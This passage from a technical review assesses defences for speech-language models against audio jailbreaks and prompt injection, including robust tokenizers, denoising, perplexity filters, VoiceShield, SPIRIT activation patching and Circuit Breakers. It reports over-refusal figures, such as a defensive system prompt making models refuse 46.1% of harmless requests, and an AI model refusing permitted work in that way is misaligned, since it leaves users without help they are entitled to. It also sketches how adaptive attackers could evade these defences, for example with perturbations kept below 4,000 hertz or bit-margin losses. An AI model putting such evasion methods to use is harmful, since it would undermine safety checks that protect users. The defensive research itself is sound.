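The main problem for a unit-based model is that every row except the second StableToken row uses features from before quantisation, which the language model in such a system never receives. Quantisation lowered StableToken's score by 5.7 points on clean speech and 7.1 under attack, and there is no corresponding result for ROSETok. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to keep the tokens unchanged, because a token can change without changing the meaning. That is reasonable for speech understanding, but it means their results don't show whether ROSETok's units are stable.

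Zhang and colleagues report no attack optimised against ROSETok itself. An attacker with a copy of ROSETok could add its encoder to T-SemAttack's four existing targets and run the attack again. They warn that ROSETok is not a complete mitigation and that its robustness depends on the training data and the assumed attacker.

Robust training lowered some scores on ordinary speech. In a smaller experiment, training on noisy input raised the score on noisy commands from 11.4 to 60.0 but lowered the score on clean commands from 69.3 to 61.1. In the main experiment, tuning on attacked speech barely changed the clean score but lowered the score under Gaussian noise by 3.6 points.

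### Whether stability helps a targeted attacker

A stable tokenizer might be harder to control for an attacker who needs particular units, but it might also preserve those units more reliably once the sound produces them.

Suppose a frame's vector is 0.2 from the border of the cell the attacker wants, and that cell is 0.5 wide. The safest place for the attacker to move the vector is the middle of the cell, 0.45 from the starting point and 0.25 from each border. Suppose that, with an ordinary tokenizer, a change of size 0.45 in the sound moves the vector there, and room noise then moves it by up to 0.3. The noise can push the vector out of the cell, so the attacker can't be sure of getting the intended unit even after moving the vector to the exact middle.

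A second tokenizer responds half as strongly to any change in the sound. The attacker needs a change of 0.9 to reach the middle, but the same room noise moves the vector by only 0.15, so the unit stays the same. The attack therefore has to be louder, but it is also more reliable.

Which effect matters more depends on the attack. An attacker who hides a perturbation under somebody else's speech can add only a little noise, so a stable tokenizer would probably prevent many of the changes the attack needs. An attacker who appends a suffix can make it as loud as the speech, and so can easily make the extra change a stable tokenizer requires. The tokenizer's stability then makes the suffix more likely to survive compression, playback and an unlucky alignment with the frames. If we treat the average edit distances above as the chance of losing a unit, five consecutive units survive noise 58% of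 the time with StableToken and 22% of the time with S3Tokenizer.

Real tokenizers are more sensitive to some changes than to others. StableToken learned to ignore noise but still respond to speech sounds. A suffix made of speech-like fragments might therefore gain the extra reliability without a larger change.

The one relevant comparison between unit-based models suggests that stable units may hinder an attacker who must keep changes to the audio subtle. AudioHijack, the prompt-injection attack that disguises its changes as an echo, was much less successful on SpeechGPT than on GLM-4-Voice, and Song and colleagues found HuBERT units more stable than GLM-4-Voice's. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the stability tests used 500 HuBERT units, while SpeechGPT has 1,000. A proper experiment would run the same targeted attack on versions of one tokenizer trained with different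 amounts of noise, and measure how much noise the attacker needs and how many units stay the same after playback.

### Cleaning the recording first

Input cleaning changes the sound before it reaches the tokenizer, in the hope of removing the attacker's perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on T-SemAttack:

- Denoising networks estimate the clean speech and remove the rest.
- Resampling lowers the sampling rate to 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 samples a second and raises it again, which removes the high frequencies.
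- Quantising the amplitude rounds each sample to a coarser scale.
- Diffusion purification, in a system called AudioPure, adds noise to the recording and then uses a generative model to turn the result back into something close to clean speech.

The table gives the word error rate of one speech recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR, which got 1.4% of words wrong on clean recordings.

| Cleaning method | Recordings with T-SemAttack | Recordings with Gaussian noise |
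|---|---|---|
| None | 103.9% | 3.9% |
| Quantising the amplitude | 73.4% | 3.0% |
| Resampling | 55.8% | 5.3% |
| Denoiser | 42.9% | 1.7% |
| DeepFilterNet3, a newer denoiser | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| AudioPure | 21.6% | 8.7% |

AudioPure removed the most damage, but the recogniser still got about a fifth of the words wrong. AudioPure also more than doubled the error rate on recordings with harmless Gaussian noise, while the denoisers improved those recordings, as expected of networks designed to remove noise. The table has no results for clean recordings passed through the defences, so the Gaussian column is the best available guide to how much the defences harm recognition of ordinary speech.

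Cleaning worked much better against a jailbreak. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) tested Qwen2-Audio against waveform perturbations optimised to make the model begin with a compliant answer. The model avoided a harmful reply to 20.5% of the attacked recordings without a defence, and to 99.2% with a denoising algorithm.

The two studies use different denoisers, models and measures, but the attacks' goals probably explain much of the contrast. T-SemAttack succeeds if the words are still wrong after cleaning, and many different disturbances can make them wrong. The jailbreak needs a precise pattern, which a small alteration can ruin. A unit attack needs an even more specific result, so cleaning would probably stop most recordings that weren't designed to survive it.

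Denoising made Qwen2-Audio slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Its word error rate rose from 2.6% to 3.4% on clean read speech and from 5.3% to 6.8% on a harder set. Adding white noise, an even simpler defence, raised the two rates to 7.3% and 21.3% at the lowest level tested. Denoising could reduce a unit-based model's performance more, since it also changes the units of harmless speech.

The attacker did not adapt to the cleaning in either study. In the experiment that Zhang and colleagues call "adaptive defense", the defender adapts by processing finished attack recordings. An adaptive attacker would include the cleaning step in the optimisation. Resampling is especially easy to plan for. At 8,000 samples a second, a recording can contain frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, so a perturbation that stays below that limit would survive all three rates largely intact.

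### Checking for improbable unit sequences

A suffix found by search often looks unlike natural speech to a model that predicts units. A defender could measure this with perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}) )

If the predictor gives the units in a sequence a geometric mean probability of 1/20, the sequence's perplexity is 20. SpeechGPT's language model learned to predict units in its first training stage, so it could compute the perplexity without a separate predictor.

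The perplexity check should cover short stretches as well as the whole input. Suppose a request has 100 units with a perplexity of 20 and the suffix has 200 units with a perplexity of 500. The perplexity of the whole input is about 171. A window covering only the suffix would give 500, which is easier to tell apart from ordinary speech.

Perplexity filtering for speech units is extrapolated from text and images, and the image results are discouraging. Rando and colleagues measured the average perplexity per token of their attacks on Chameleon, which turns images into tokens. Adding text suffixes found with GCG raised a prompt's perplexity by 2.51, whereas adversarial images lowered it by more than 1 compared with harmless images. A filter that rejects high perplexity would therefore have passed the adversarial images, even though they were not optimised to produce probable tokens.

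A search over speech units resembles GCG more than the image attack, so its suffixes may well have high perplexity at first. An attacker who knew about the filter could add log-perplexity to the loss, or draw candidates only from units to which the model assigns high probability. Either change leaves fewer useful candidates and would probably lengthen the search, but it might also help the attacker, since sequences that resemble speech should be easier to turn into sound.

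The filter would also reject some harmless recordings. Music, coughing and traffic can all produce sequences that are rare in speech, and so can accents or languages that were scarce in the predictor's training data. Setting the threshold would require recordings of all these, to measure the share that the filter wrongly rejects.

### Moderating the transcript or the response

A separate speech recogniser could transcribe the recording and pass the text to a moderation filter, which judges the meaning of a request or reply. This should catch many attacks that keep the spoken request, including AdvWave's, because the suffix targets the speech-language model and not the recogniser. It wouldn't catch clips made entirely of units from the search, because they contain no intelligible request. T-SemAttack could also corrupt the transcript, though it would damage the request too.

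Feng and colleagues tested a related defence, VoiceShield, which classifies the audio directly with a network based on Whisper. They tried it on ten open models and compared it with a system prompt instructing the model to be careful. The attacks included harmful instructions spoken outright, fictional framing, and a search over 20 versions of the request with different voices, accents and emotions.

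| Defence | Instructions spoken outright | Fictional framing | Best of 20 voices | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 0.4% | 16.2% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive system prompt | 7.3% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the plainly spoken attacks but hardly affected the search over voices. The system prompt was more effective overall, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. The voice search adapts to the defence in a limited way, since it succeeds if any of the 20 versions gets through. Feng and colleagues did not test attacks that use a model's weights or search over units.

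A filter on the response doesn't depend on how the attacker produced the input. It is more promising than an input filter for clips without a spoken request, because the forbidden topic first appears in the reply. SpeechGPT normally writes its reply as text before it generates speech, so a filter could check the text before the user hears anything. A model that produces speech directly would need a speech recogniser on its output, which adds delay.

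In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues found that the best prompt-level defence lowered the average attack success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and the best response-level defence lowered it by 18.0. The benchmark's strongest attack succeeded 96.2% of the time on average without a defence, so most attempts would still succeed after a reduction of that size. The prompt-level defences also made the models less useful on ordinary tasks. Peng and colleagues call for defences designed specifically for audio.

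Response moderation can miss prompt injection because the injected response may be harmless in itself. For example, if an attacker makes an assistant say that tomorrow's meeting is cancelled, a filter for dangerous content is unlikely to block it. An attacker could also request forbidden content in a form that the filter doesn't recognise, although longer and more unusual target responses are harder to elicit.

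### Replacing disturbed activations

Djanibekov and colleagues developed SPIRIT as a defence that would harm ordinary speech less than cleaning does. It changes some of the model's activations, the numbers its neurons output while processing a recording, but not its weights. The method is based on the idea that an attack depends on a small set of neurons that react strongly to noise.

To find these neurons, they ran the model on a recording x and on its attacked version x + δ, and averaged the difference over the L positions in the sequence:

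Δ_i = (1/L) Σ_n |A_i(x + δ, n) − A_i(x, n)|

Here A_i is the activation of neuron i. A neuron whose activation goes from 0.2 to 0.9 at every position has a Δ of 0.7. The defence uses activation patching. It selects the neurons with the highest Δ, between 0.1% and 20% of the total, and replaces their activations with those from a clean version of the recording. Djanibekov and colleagues also tried setting the selected activations to zero or adding 1 to them.

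They report that patching can raise robustness to 99% on Qwen2-Audio. The table compares the effects of patching and the simpler defences on ordinary recordings. The chat score is an automatic rating from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Denoising alone | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 3.2% | 5.9% | 6.80 |
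| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 2.9% | 6.3% | 6.41 |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder | 85.9% | 90.7% | 5.97 |

Adding a constant to the audio encoder (last row) gave a high defence success rate, but the model could barely recognise speech afterwards. The test counts a reply as safe if it lacks affirmative or harmful content, so nonsense also counts as safe. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and therefore measure usefulness separately.

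Patching in the language model reduces usefulness less than denoising does on all three measures. But its safety and usefulness figures come from different versions of the defence. For the safety test, Djanibekov and colleagues patched in activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender doesn't have. For the usefulness test, they used a denoised copy of the input, as a deployed system would. They therefore report no safety figure for the deployable version. Its safety may be high, since denoising alone reached 99.2%. In that case, the advantage of patching over denoising would be usefulness rather than safety. Patching also triples the amount of inference, on top of the computation for denoising.

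The attacker had full access to Qwen2-Audio but optimised the attack recordings against the unprotected model, without adapting them to SPIRIT. The results therefore don't establish Djanibekov and colleagues' claim that a defence which withstands such a capable attacker also withstands weaker ones. An adaptive attacker would try to find a perturbation that survives denoising, because the replacement activations would then also carry the attack.

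SPIRIT might not work directly on a unit-based model that merges repeated units. Patching requires the two versions of the recording to line up position by position. If denoising changes a few units, merging can shorten one sequence and shift everything after that point. A developer could run the language model on unmerged units, but SpeechGPT was not trained on such sequences.

### Circuit Breakers

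Another model-side defence, Circuit Breakers, trains the language model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. It acts on what the model is about to generate, so it might work regardless of the type of input.

Rando and colleagues tested this on Chameleon by training the defence on text only and then attacking the protected model with both text and images. As in their other experiments, they used a tokenizer shortcut to get gradients past the quantiser.

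| Attack, optimised for each request | Success on the original model | Success with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Text suffix found with GCG | 63.8% | 10.0% |

The defence worked at least as well on images as on the kind of input it was trained on. Success on images was also measured with the shortcut in place, which favours the attacker. An attack image optimised on 20 requests and tested on others was somewhat more successful, at 10.0%, compared with 72.5% for the same attack on the original model.

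Rando and colleagues ran the most adaptive evaluation of any defence discussed here, because they created new images and suffixes on the protected model. However, they kept the same kind of objective, which is to raise the probability of a compliant opening. A more determined attacker could also optimise the internal representations directly to avoid triggering the disruption.

The defence often made Chameleon produce gibberish with long runs of special characters, which the automatic judges sometimes counted as successful jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues excluded replies with more than 15 special characters. They describe Chameleon as overly cautious even without the defence and give no results for ordinary requests, so how much the defence harms normal use is unknown.

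SpeechGPT uses one vocabulary for text and speech units, as Chameleon does for text and images, so the same defence could plausibly work on it. The defence transferred from text to images, but it may not transfer from text to speech units. That would depend on whether SpeechGPT represents a harmful answer the same way when the prompt is spoken as when it is written. The clips with no spoken request would be a good test, because they contain nothing for an input-side defence to recognise, but the model still has to produce the harmful answer for the attack to succeed.

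### Running an adaptive test on speech units

An adaptive attack on a protected unit-based model would repeat both stages of the original attack with the defence in place. The search over units would use the protected language model's loss, plus a perplexity term if the system checks for improbable sequences. The waveform optimisation would then pass each candidate sound through the cleaning step and the new tokenizer before comparing its units with the chosen ones.

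Some defences block gradients without removing the weakness. StableToken's final step keeps only the signs of its numbers, so the gradient of the unit with respect to the sound is zero almost everywhere, just as it is for k-means. An attack that relied on this gradient would fail and make the tokenizer look secure. The numbers before that step still have useful gradients. For each of the 13 bits, the attacker could penalise the branches whose number has the wrong sign:

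L_bits = Σ_j Σ_i max(0, m − b_j · p_{i,j})

Here b_j is the desired bit (−1 or +1), p_{i,j} is branch i's output for that bit, and m is a safety margin. A unit is correct when at least three of the five branches have the right sign for every bit.

Attackers have to adapt differently to random defences. If the system picks one of three resampling rates for each recording, a sound fitted to one rate may fail at the other two. The attacker can minimise the average loss over all three, which takes three passes through the encoder at each step. AudioPure adds fresh noise every time, so the attacker would have to average over many samples, running a diffusion model for each. Some of AudioPure's protection against a real attacker may come from the amount of computation this requires.
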